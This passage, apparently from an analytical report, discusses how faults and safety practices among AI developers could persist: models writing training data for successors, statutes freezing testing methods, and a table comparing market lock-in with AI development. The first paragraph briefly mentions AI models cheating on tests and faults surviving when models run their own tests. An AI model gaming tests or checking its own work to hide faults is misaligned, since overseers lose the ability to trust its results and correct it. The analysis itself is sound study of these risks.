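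Existing models could also pass on their faults if they write the training data for their successors and check the results. After ten generations, a fault would shrink to 35% of its original size if each generation inherited 90% of it, but would grow by 63% if each inherited 105%. Anthropic's Opus models cheated much less from one version to the next, so developers so far seem able to remove at least some faults faster than models pass them on. But outsiders can test for cheating. A fault that the tests miss could survive, especially if the models themselves run the tests.

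Law can also preserve early choices. The engineers' case is 48 years old and may still restrict agreements on AI safety. If Congress wrote the testing methods of 2026 into a statute, companies would hire staff and build systems around them, and would then have reasons to oppose better methods. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection warns that a statutory exemption could become obsolete as technology develops, and prefers guidance because agencies can change it more easily. Guidance can also disappear quickly, as the guidelines of 2000 did after 24 years, without a replacement.

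A legal standard normally applies to every developer in a country. It could hold the whole industry to a weak or a strong standard, but it would rarely keep one developer careful and another careless.

### What carries over from markets to developers

The table separates lasting differences between developers from a lasting outcome that the whole industry shares.

| Feature of the market models | Does it carry over? | Lasting differences between developers | Lasting outcome for the whole industry |
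|---|---|---|---|
| The same start can end in different ways | Yes, as a possibility | Possible | Possible |
| Many small actors | No, one company can tip the industry | Easier to start, not necessarily lasting | Easier to start and often easier to leave |
| No communication | No, but antitrust law limits agreements | Less likely | Less likely if companies may agree to leave it |
| Fixed rules and payoffs | No | Less likely | Less likely, and timing matters more |
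| Separate runs | No, developers share staff, research and models | Less likely | More likely |
| Buyers who keep their first choice | Only in part | Less likely | Racing may last longer, because a pause costs more customers |
| A single state variable | No | A clean split is less likely | Possible in one part of safety and not in others |
| A collapse affects one run only | No, a catastrophe could affect everyone | Less likely | A catastrophe could be permanent |
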